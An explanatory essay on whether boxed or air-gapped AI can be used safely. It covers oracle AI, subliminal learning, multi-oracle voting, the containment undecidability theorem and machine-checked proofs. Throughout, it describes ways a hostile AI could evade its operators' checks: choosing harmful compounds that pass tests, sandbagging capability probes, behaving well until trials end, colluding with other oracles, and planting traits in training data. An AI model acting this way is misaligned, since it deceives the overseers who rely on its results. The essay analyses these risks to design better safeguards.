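1. A result is useful only if it changes what the operators do.
2. The most valuable results are those that the operators could not have found themselves and cannot fully check.
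3. A misaligned AI will choose, from the results that pass the operators' checks, one that serves its own aims.
4. So when operators act on the most valuable results, their safety depends on their checks or on the AI's aims, and not on the box.

This conclusion is weaker than the slogan that a useful box can't be safe, because it allows that good checks could make a box both useful and safe. It also doesn't affect the case for air gaps as a defence against escape.

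### Where the argument came from

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked how people could create an AI far more intelligent than themselves without losing control of it. He suggested developing it inside a simulated world and observing it there before giving it any access to the real one. Ideally this would be a "leakproof singularity", in which machine intelligence could grow explosively without anything getting out of the simulation. Chalmers concluded that the ideal was impossible or at least pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be of any use to them, and even watching the simulation lets some information out.

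Chalmers worried mainly about escape. He expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what would persuade its observers to release it, so he advised developers to keep information about themselves from reaching it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) found that even an oracle is hard to control. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes two dangers that don't involve escape. The AI could give people brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", or it could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off. The fourteenth compound is an example of the first danger. The second could arise even if every answer were good, because after five years of excellent lists the laboratory might let its best chemists go and have nobody left who could check the next one.

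In 2022, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that no result people could check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He may well be right, but this doesn't affect the laboratory, which only wants a new drug.

He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make it harmless, but such an AI is "safe, but useless". They then imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to turn its ideas into miraculous new technology. She will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act on the world through her. They think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate Alice too, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

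### How much the operators have to change

The first premise is hard to deny, since a list that nobody reads cannot help or hurt the chemists. It also applies to researchers who run an AI only to study it, because they hope to learn something that will change how they treat it.

But the premise doesn't imply that the change has to be large or open-ended. According to the supplement, an AI can use any channel of influence "to do things you don't like". That holds in Yampolskiy's example of a scientist with two possible cures, but the worst the AI can do there is delay the better one, if the scientist tests both properly. A useful answer is dangerous only if some of the actions it might lead to are harmful and the operators can't tell which ones.

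### Whether checking is harder than finding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which makes the second premise look doubtful at first. A chemist might search for years for a compound that kills a resistant bacterium, then confirm in a day or two that a particular compound does so in a dish. If every valuable result could be checked this way, isolating the AI and testing its answers in a lab would be enough to use it safely.

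But the dish test shows only that the compound kills the bacterium. The chemists also need to know that the compound is harmless, and no single test can show that, because people will store it in different places, mix it with different things and take it in different doses. The supplement compares checking a superintelligence's invention to inspecting a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick the inspector.

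That comparison is too pessimistic when applied to the laboratory, because chemists know a good deal about small molecules and can test for many kinds of harm.

| What is wrong with the compound | Would the laboratory's tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't work | Yes, usually within days |
| It quickly poisons cells or animals | Usually |
| It explodes when heated | Yes, if the chemists heat a tiny sample first |
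| It turns into a poison after months in a warm storeroom | Only if they store it for that long or speed up its ageing |
| It forms a poison when mixed with another compound on the list | Only if they test all 190 pairs |
| It harms one person in 10,000 | Probably not: a trial of 3,000 people would include nobody it harms 74% of the time |
| It causes an illness ten years later | Rarely |
| It is easy to turn into a weapon | Not by testing, though an expert might recognise the danger from its structure |

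The chemists can close some of these gaps. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C of warming, so six weeks at 45°C can stand in for six months at 25°C. This warmer test would reveal the problem with the fourteenth compound if heat drives its breakdown. But if the cause is damp air slowly getting past the bottle cap, six weeks in a dry oven could miss it.

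Chemists face the same gaps in testing with compounds they find themselves, and they manage reasonably well. But a harmful compound found by chemists gets past the tests only by bad luck, while a hostile AI that knew the tests could look for one that would pass them. The laboratory's past safety record is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the AI's list.

### Trials in stages

Even if the chemists can't rule out every harm, they can limit how much damage one compound does before they notice. They could make a gram, watch it for a while and then make more. This works well against harms that appear quickly.

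How well a gradual increase in production protects against delayed harms depends on how long the chemists wait between increases. Suppose a compound turns poisonous six months after it is made, and they make one gram in January and ten times as much each month after that. By July, when the first gram turns poisonous, they will be making a tonne. If they wait six months before each tenfold increase, they will have made only about a gram when the poison appears, but a safe compound will take three years to reach a tonne. The chemists can't wait out every possible delay, but they can make the AI's task harder by ruling out the short ones.

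Staged trials suit chemicals better than software. A compound breaks down at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it, but a program can check the date or count its users and behave well until the trial is over.

### Whether the AI has a harmful result to choose

The third premise covers any result that serves the AI's aims, harmful or not. An AI that wants the chemists' approval might do best by giving them 20 good compounds. The argument establishes a danger only if some harmful result would pass the checks and the AI both wants that result and can find it.

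An AI with modest abilities could be useful to chemists and still be unable to sabotage its list of compounds by including one that becomes harmful in storage. It might predict very well which compounds stick to a certain protein, but have no idea what they turn into after six months in a warehouse. If it knows no more than the chemists about how compounds break down, it can't deliberately choose one that will get past them.

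One reply is that a model that understands chemistry well enough to find surprising drugs will probably also understand surprising poisons. This is plausible for a general-purpose model but much less so for a small one trained only on protein measurements. Nobody knows how capable an AI can become before the knowledge that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. Chemists could test its knowledge by asking about compounds whose breakdown they already understand, but a hostile AI might deliberately give wrong answers to appear less capable.

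Tempting an AI to catch it misbehaving has the same weakness. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses "honey-pots", valuable resources that the AI could reach but is ordered to leave alone. They are useful early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. The paper compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve weren't smarter than God.

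### Asking several AIs

If the chemists don't trust one AI, they can do what the same paper proposes and put their question to a few slightly different oracles that can't communicate. A lie succeeds only if the oracles all happen to tell it, so each has a reason to tell the truth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that a simple program could compare the answers and show them to people only if they agreed.

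Three honest AIs would seldom choose the same 20 compounds out of 1,000, so the laboratory would need a looser rule, such as making only the compounds that at least two of the three recommend. A single hostile AI could then get a poison onto the final list only if at least one of the others also named it. If the other two chose at random, that would happen about 4% of the time.

But honest AIs don't choose at random. The fourteenth compound looks excellent in the data, so one of them may well recommend it in good faith. The comparison would then fail even though only one AI had lied. Comparing AIs is a good way to catch a lie that the others have no reason to tell, but it works poorly when the others can't see the danger either.

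The other difficulty is that the AIs could collude. The scheme works best if they are very different and don't know one another's motives. This is one of the few cases where the paper sees much benefit in limiting what an oracle is told. Three copies of one model would fail this condition, because they could coordinate without communicating. Models from different companies are a better choice, but they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

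### When the reader is another machine

A result can also leave the box and have an effect, without misleading anybody, if it is used to train another model. Suppose the sealed AI predicts a score for each of 100,000 molecules, and the chemists use the scores to train a second language model, which will screen compounds on an ordinary networked computer. The file contains only numbers, and a chemist could read every line and find nothing wrong.

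In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that data like this can pass on a model's traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with variations. Its usual form is:

1. Researchers take one copy of a language model, the teacher, and give it a trait such as a love of owls, either through instructions or through extra training.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
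3. A filter discards any reply that contains something other than numbers. In the original experiments it removed 23–38% of them, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. The researchers train another copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Student models often pick up their teacher model's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 lists from teachers that loved cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model.

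Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, continued the process for ten generations, training each new student only on numbers generated by the previous model. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after the first generation and 21.1% after the tenth, while the original model never mentioned one in 300 answers. These rates may be higher than usual because the team chose two of its three starting teachers for how often their replies passed the filter.

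They also found that the trait could persist without showing in what the students wrote. When they removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed traces of the trait. A laboratory that tested its screening model only under those conditions would have missed the trait.

Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from one model to another only if both came from the same base model, or from bases that behaved very similarly. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change d to the base model's internal numbers. On any input, its output then differs from the base model's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each internal number affects the output. A student that starts from the same base and takes a small step towards copying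 the teacher's output changes its own internal numbers in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is:

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher and usually brings it closer, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student comes from a different base, its J is different and the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

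*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. It compared students with control models trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical rise in the probability of naming that animal when this happened.

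| Teacher and student | Share of students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting numbers, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of these models were very small, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. A laboratory can greatly reduce the risk by training its screening model from a different base. It could also fit a simple statistical formula to the scores instead of using a language model.

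The 20 names carry far too little data for subliminal learning. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. At one list a month, the laboratory would need more than 800 years to collect 10,000 lists. The laboratory should also keep the AI's raw probabilities in the locked room. Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its finished text.

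*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) shows that a model's preferences can be changed without a teacher model. Long and Paulo started with truly random numbers and predicted how much each one would push a model towards naming a certain animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model with some of the numbers left out, which was enough to change its stated favourite. An AI that only selects from genuine data might therefore be able to influence another model, even if every item it selects is correct. It would need to know that model well, because different numbers worked for different models.

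No AI planted a trait on purpose in these experiments, and the effect can be crude. In Amjith and colleagues' work, students of teachers that hated cats still named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time. But the experiments support the second premise for this kind of result, because neither reading the data nor filtering out everything except numbers reveals what a model will learn from it. The available defences are partial. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one that compares models trained on several datasets and suppresses traits that only a minority show, but each model still learns the trait in its own data.

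### What the box adds to the checks

The argument's conclusion goes too far in treating checks and containment as alternatives, because most checks need some containment to work. An AI connected to the laboratory's network could alter the results of the storage test or cancel it. It could also agree on a poison with the other AIs meant to check its list. An AI in a locked room can do neither, so the chemists can trust their tests much more.

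This is a good reason to treat containment as one layer among several, but the layers have to guard against the same danger. If three independent safeguards against escape each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Yet none of them would stop the chemists from making the fourteenth compound. The laboratory needs several other safeguards for that, such as storage tests, staged trials and a second AI.

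In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong defended containment along partly similar lines. Most of the measures the contributor proposed, such as rotating staff in shifts and keeping the AI's writing dry, deal with manipulation. Only a suggestion to keep the AI away from certain sensitive topics would do much about a bad compound. The contributor also argued that an incomplete box at least gains time, whereas an AI with almost the right aims could be catastrophic. This is a fair point about escape but less convincing for results, because an AI with almost the right aims would probably give the laboratory a better list than a hostile one in a perfect box.

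Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American think tank RAND, are more optimistic than Yudkowsky about existing methods. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. They imagine one called AIvan trying to intercept a message between two people. As AIvan grows more powerful, the defenders take their secret keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks and finally use a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing can break. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't expect perfect security, but they hope such measures will slow an attacker and make it easier to detect.

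One critic objected that human attackers had already beaten several of these safeguards, as Stuxnet did with air gaps. A more basic problem is that the laboratory's situation is different, because AIvan is an eavesdropper. Nobody asks it for advice, so the defenders can succeed without using anything it produces. The chemists are at risk because they act on the AI's recommendations, and a one-time pad would keep the fourteenth name secret without making it safe to use. The idea of making attacks harder does still apply, since each new test leaves a hostile AI with fewer harmful compounds to choose from and more chances of being caught.

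*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* offers another reason to prefer a boxed oracle to an AI that acts freely. Libertarians and communists would disagree about what a free AI should do with the world, but they could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately, so a safe oracle should be easier to specify. This argument holds for a question with a correct answer, like "how fast does this compound break down at 25°C?", but the answer to "Which 20 should we make?" also depends on how much risk is worth taking for a promising drug. The chemists would do better to ask the AI for facts they can test and weigh the risks themselves.

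Even critics who expect a superintelligence to get out of any box often accept that a box could hold weaker systems for a while. A participant in one online discussion compared this to playing the chess program Stockfish, which would win every time without its queen but usually lose without its rooks as well. Another hoped that boxing might gain a few months, or maybe years. Chalmers recommended simulated worlds for early AIs, although he thought a leakproof one was impossible. Developers could slow the simulation down while they studied it, and remove the barriers gradually if they liked what they saw.

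### Whether developers will pay for it

The extra time helps only if developers are willing to isolate their models. The supplement's answer to whether they can just keep an AI in a box is "They won't." It argues that companies will keep connecting their models to everything because an AI with access to people's email and the web earns more money, and that a company that held back would lose to a more reckless one. OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to cut off internet access during training suggests that this is too pessimistic about training, where isolation is only somewhat inconvenient. Isolation after release would be much more expensive, because customers pay for models that can act in the world.

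The LessWrong contributor accepted that companies would resist and concluded that governments should make them comply, as they do with nuclear power stations. The laboratory doesn't need such a law to protect itself from its own AI, because it wants only one list a month, and the spare computer and locked room needed for that cost very little. The storage tests and staged trials cost far more, and a rival that skipped them could be selling its first drug while the laboratory's chemists were still testing how their gram keeps in storage.

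## The theorem that no program can decide whether an AI will do harm

The chemists could skip the laboratory's six-month storage test if a program could inspect the sealed AI beforehand and report whether its answer would harm anyone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that no program can do this reliably for every AI. A journal published a revised version five years later. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the proof supports.

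### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero obviously finishes, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number obviously doesn't. Other cases are much harder to judge. A program could try one set of whole numbers after another, looking for an exception to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stop if it found one. It would never stop, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that.

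The halting problem asks for a single program that settles all such cases. Given any program and any input, it must always finish and correctly answer whether that program would stop on that input. Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no such program can exist. The usual proof is short:

1. Suppose the program does exist, and call it Halts(P, I). It answers "yes" if program P stops on input I, and "no" if P runs forever.
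2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program or even to itself. Write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to find out whether P would stop when given its own text.
3. If Halts answers "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halts answers "no", Contrary stops at once.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halts predicts that it will stop, it runs forever. If Halts predicts that it will run forever, it stops.

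Halts is wrong either way, so it can't be the perfect program we assumed in step 1. The same argument rules out any other candidate. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem like this undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly answers whether running program R on data D would harm people.
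2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. Running T does no harm in itself, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and not otherwise.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If Harm answers "yes", T stops on I. If it answers "no", T runs forever.
5. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

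Nobody ever has to run HaltHarm, because the checker needs only its text.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove the theorem about containment by imagining a controller that lets a program run if it is harmless and blocks it if it isn't. Anyone could use this controller as a harm-checker by seeing which programs it blocked, so the controller can't exist either. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that at least one of the actions open to it harms people.

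### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program and every input. It leaves open whether a checker could be right about most programs, and whether somebody could show that a particular AI is harmless. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges in its glossary that the halting problem makes only some programs unpredictable.

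The theorem also leaves open whether isolating an AI would work, because its proof assumes perfect isolation. Step 3 requires T to be harmless while it runs, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, "is isolated from the external world". They also expect the checker to simulate suspect programs in isolation.

The paper's title makes more sense given its definition of containment, under which a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". A computer buried in concrete would fail this test, because the concrete would block harmless programs too. The theorem is therefore closer to the argument that a box cannot be both useful and safe than to any claim about escape.

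A physical barrier doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do. The laboratory's sealed machine has no network connection, whatever program it runs. Yuan (2021) quotes Alfonseca asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't possible, but prisons hold most of their inmates even though no one can predict what each of them will do.

### Refusals, deadlines and finite memory

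The proof also depends on the checker always answering yes or no. If it may also answer "unknown", the contradiction disappears, because we can't infer anything about T from an "unknown" for HaltHarm. The operators would then refuse to run any program that gets this answer. A checker that answered "unknown" for every program would never approve a harmful one. A more useful checker would approve the programs it could prove harmless and answer "unknown" for the rest, including some harmless ones.

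*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), an earlier attempt to apply the halting problem to machine behaviour, makes a similar point. Any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many cases, but it can answer others correctly, and it can fail by giving no definite answer. Operators can therefore set a deadline and treat the lack of an answer as a refusal, so Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, went too far when he said in the Max Planck Society press release that the result in effect makes a containment algorithm "unusable".

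Unlike the 2016 version, the 2021 version says that approximate checkers might help, but that they would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" at best. Operators can still choose which kind of error to accept. If the checker approves only programs it can prove harmless, its only errors will be refusals of harmless programs.

The laboratory also limits how long its AI can run. Whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps is decidable, because a checker can run it for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. The checker could test HaltHarm the same way, with the harmful routine disconnected. This takes about as long as running the program for real, but the laboratory already does something similar when it runs the AI for a week in a locked room. The operators can wait and read the list instead of having to predict it.

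Unlike Turing's idealised computer, real computers have limited memory. A computer with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b different states. If a program receives no new data and runs for more than 2^b steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will then repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore run the program for that long, and if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. So the halting problem is decidable for any real machine, but the wait quickly becomes impractical as memory grows, even at a billion steps a second.

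| Memory | Possible states | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| 64 gigabytes | a number with about 154 billion digits | a number of years with about 154 billion digits |

### Every program and this program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied the month after the journal version appeared, worried that press coverage would discourage work on AI safety. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do, even though no procedure can predict what every program will do. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

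CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs. Engineers could design one that didn't, and it is hard to see why a machine would need to run them to solve real problems. A person could work through any program with pencil and paper, but people choose what to work on for reasons that others can often guess.

This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't make today's AI systems easy to check. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, so a model with a maximum answer length always stops, and the halting problem doesn't arise. But nobody can prove what such a model will write for every possible input, because it contains billions of numbers that no engineer chose by hand. CSER accepted that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and called this a great potential source of risk.

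Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, the programs of a given size that do the most before halting. They measured size in states, which are roughly the separate rules that a simple Turing machine follows. When they wrote, nobody had identified the five-state busy beaver, because about 40 programs remained unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since done so in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state programs halts, and had a computer check the whole proof. The longest-running program that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. They therefore solved the halting problem for every program of that size, even though no general method for solving it exists.

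The six-state case may be much harder. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, solving it requires determining whether a program called Antihydra ever stops, which means answering a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that repeatedly applying a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers always leads to 1.) theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a 230-state program that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

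CSER noted that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Ordinary engineers are unlikely to make that effort, but a hostile AI might. The operators' best response would be to refuse any program they couldn't check.

### Rice's theorem

CSER traced the core of the proof to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that halting is only one of many undecidable properties. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to argue that no program can decide whether a machine is intelligent, so people might not know when superintelligence existed.

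Alfonseca et al. (2021) stated Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property that some machines have and others lack. Having exactly five states is such a property, and anyone can check it by counting. The theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on what a machine outputs for each input. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argued that intelligence and containment may also depend on how the machine works. If ChatGPT took a year to reply to each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, even if its answers were the same. And a program that gives a harmless answer might first write a secret into its memory and then erase it, letting anyone watching the memory read the secret. Rice's theorem alone therefore can't settle whether either property is decidable.

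This undermines the claim about intelligence more than the claim about harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved directly. Fox still suspected that containment is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky and Corwin had persuaded gatekeepers to release them in AI-box games. That is a poor reason, because persuading a gatekeeper has no bearing on whether an algorithm can classify every possible machine.

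### Yampolskiy's 91%

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepted that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that developers don't have to control a machine that arrived from outer space, because they can design their own. Yampolskiy agreed in theory but thought that in practice developers would still end up with an arbitrary AI.

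His evidence was conference attendance. A leading machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, which suggests that about 1% of researchers give priority to safety. If those researchers were ten times as productive as the others, their chance of building the first general AI would be:

(10 × 100) ÷ (10 × 100 + 9,900) ≈ 9%

That leaves a 91% chance of an AI whose developers didn't design it for safety from the start. He concluded that AI safety researchers probably won't avoid the limits Rice discovered.

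The estimate is crude, but the bigger problem is that it uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. The theorem is about a checker that must handle every program anyone could write, while the estimate calls an AI arbitrary if somebody built it without much thought for safety. Even careless developers would have built one particular AI, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking that one, though it might well be too complicated to check.

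Yampolskiy also called safety "the most non-trivial property possible". In Rice's theorem, a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, so one property can't be more non-trivial than another. He supports his wider conclusion, that people can never fully control advanced AI, with other arguments from philosophy, economics and engineering, and it could be right even though this argument fails.

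### A program that prints 20 numbers

Suppose the chemists replaced the AI with a two-line program that prints 20 compound numbers, including the fourteenth compound's, and then stops. They could predict exactly what it would do, but they wouldn't know whether the list would harm anyone, because that depends on the storeroom and on what they do with the list.

Harm(R, D) takes only a program, R, and its data, D, so D would have to include the storeroom and the chemists. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by letting D describe the state of the world. No laboratory could write such a description, so none could use a perfect harm-checker even if one existed.

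For the lists themselves, the question is decidable in the mathematical sense. There are only about 3.4 × 10^41 possible lists, so for a given storeroom and way of handling the compounds, an enormous table could hold the right verdict on each, and a program that looked up its answers there would never be wrong. But nobody knows what to put in the table, and the chemists would have to study or test the fourteenth compound to fill in the entries that include it.

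The theorem matters more to operators who ask the AI for software. People may run a program on endlessly many inputs that nobody has tried, and no checker can separate every safe program from every harmful one. The operators can still require the AI to supply a proof of safety with the program, and refuse to run the program if the proof fails.

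## Results that a machine can check

Operators who run a program only if it comes with a valid proof don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Mathematics allows a purer version of this rule, since the operators may want to know only that a proof exists.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding flaws in her plan. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing. Bob still objects, because an AI that advises people on policy can steer the future with its answers. Finally Alice suggests that the AI should only prove theorems chosen in advance. A verifier would check each proof and output 0 or 1, and thermite would then destroy it. Bob agrees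 that this might work.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, if the list contains "A" and "if A, then B", the next line may be "B". A proof checker is a program that rejects the list if any line breaks the rules. Checking a finished proof is routine, although no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

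With USB sticks, the procedure could go like this:

1. The operators write a theorem in a formal language and carry it into the locked room.
2. The AI runs for exactly a week and writes a file, which may or may not be a proof, to a fresh stick.
3. An operator takes the stick, unread, to a second isolated computer. This holds only the proof checker and the operators' own copy of the theorem.
4. At a set time, the second computer lights a green lamp if the file proves that theorem and a red lamp if it doesn't.
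5. The operators destroy the stick and the second computer.

Operators can ask an air-gapped AI to prove a theorem and have a machine check the proof, lighting a green lamp at a set time if the proof is valid. The operators see only the lamp, so they learn one bit, which is whether the proof passed. The machine must check the proof against the operators' own copy of the theorem, because an AI that could swap in another one might prove that 1 + 1 = 2 and get a green lamp. The set time prevents the AI from sending a signal through how long its proof takes to check.

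A machine-checked proof is safer than an ordinary yes-or-no answer, which a hostile AI can falsify in either direction. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the axioms or the checker are faulty. Acceptance by the checker is therefore strong evidence that the theorem is true. The operators learn very little from a rejection, because the theorem may be false, or the AI may have failed to prove it or decided not to.

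The USB stick itself is still a danger, because an attack like BadUSB could make the second computer light the green lamp. The operators can make this harder by sending the file over a one-way cable and checking it on several different kinds of computer.

### Why the author doesn't matter

People who rely on an expert have to consider the expert's competence and motives, but a proof checker tests only the proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker can also be much simpler than the AI, since it only has to follow a proof, not find one.

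In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes computer-checked results, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. That is a reasonable standard for a mathematician, but the authority here is a program that anyone can inspect and run again, which is much better than having to trust an author who may be hostile.

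### The Riemann hypothesis

Alice gave the example of asking her oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independently written checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish reading the proof.

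*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result the next day. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had settled how to state the hypothesis before anyone had a proof (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then tested the proof, working from an "inert export", a file of plain data, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. The export served much the same purpose as the oracle's second computer.

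Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, but it still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Nobody had sealed Claude in a room or destroyed the proof, but the certification didn't depend on Claude's honesty or on anyone following its reasoning.

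### When the theorem says the wrong thing

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, which may not mean what the operators think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the obvious way of writing the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do the oracle's operators little harm, because a false statement has no proof and they would get a red lamp.

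A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another can't give a result below zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this rule to write a version of the conjecture that the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement they received.

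An expert would probably notice the problem in a two-line statement, but stating some theorems takes thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to Xena, the meaning of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library, and nobody was known to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. A hostile AI that wrote the definitions could change the theorem's meaning and then prove the altered version.

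Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI may change a written proof's meaning when translating it into Lean, so a successful check doesn't show that the written version is correct. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

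The oracle avoids most of this trouble, because its operators write the statement themselves and never see a written proof. They still have to translate their question into a formal statement, and the checker can't detect a mistake in that translation.

### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann thought it would be "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" a small, verified checker. Serious bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, used to be very rare. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody ever reported one that allowed false proofs in Lean 3, the previous version.

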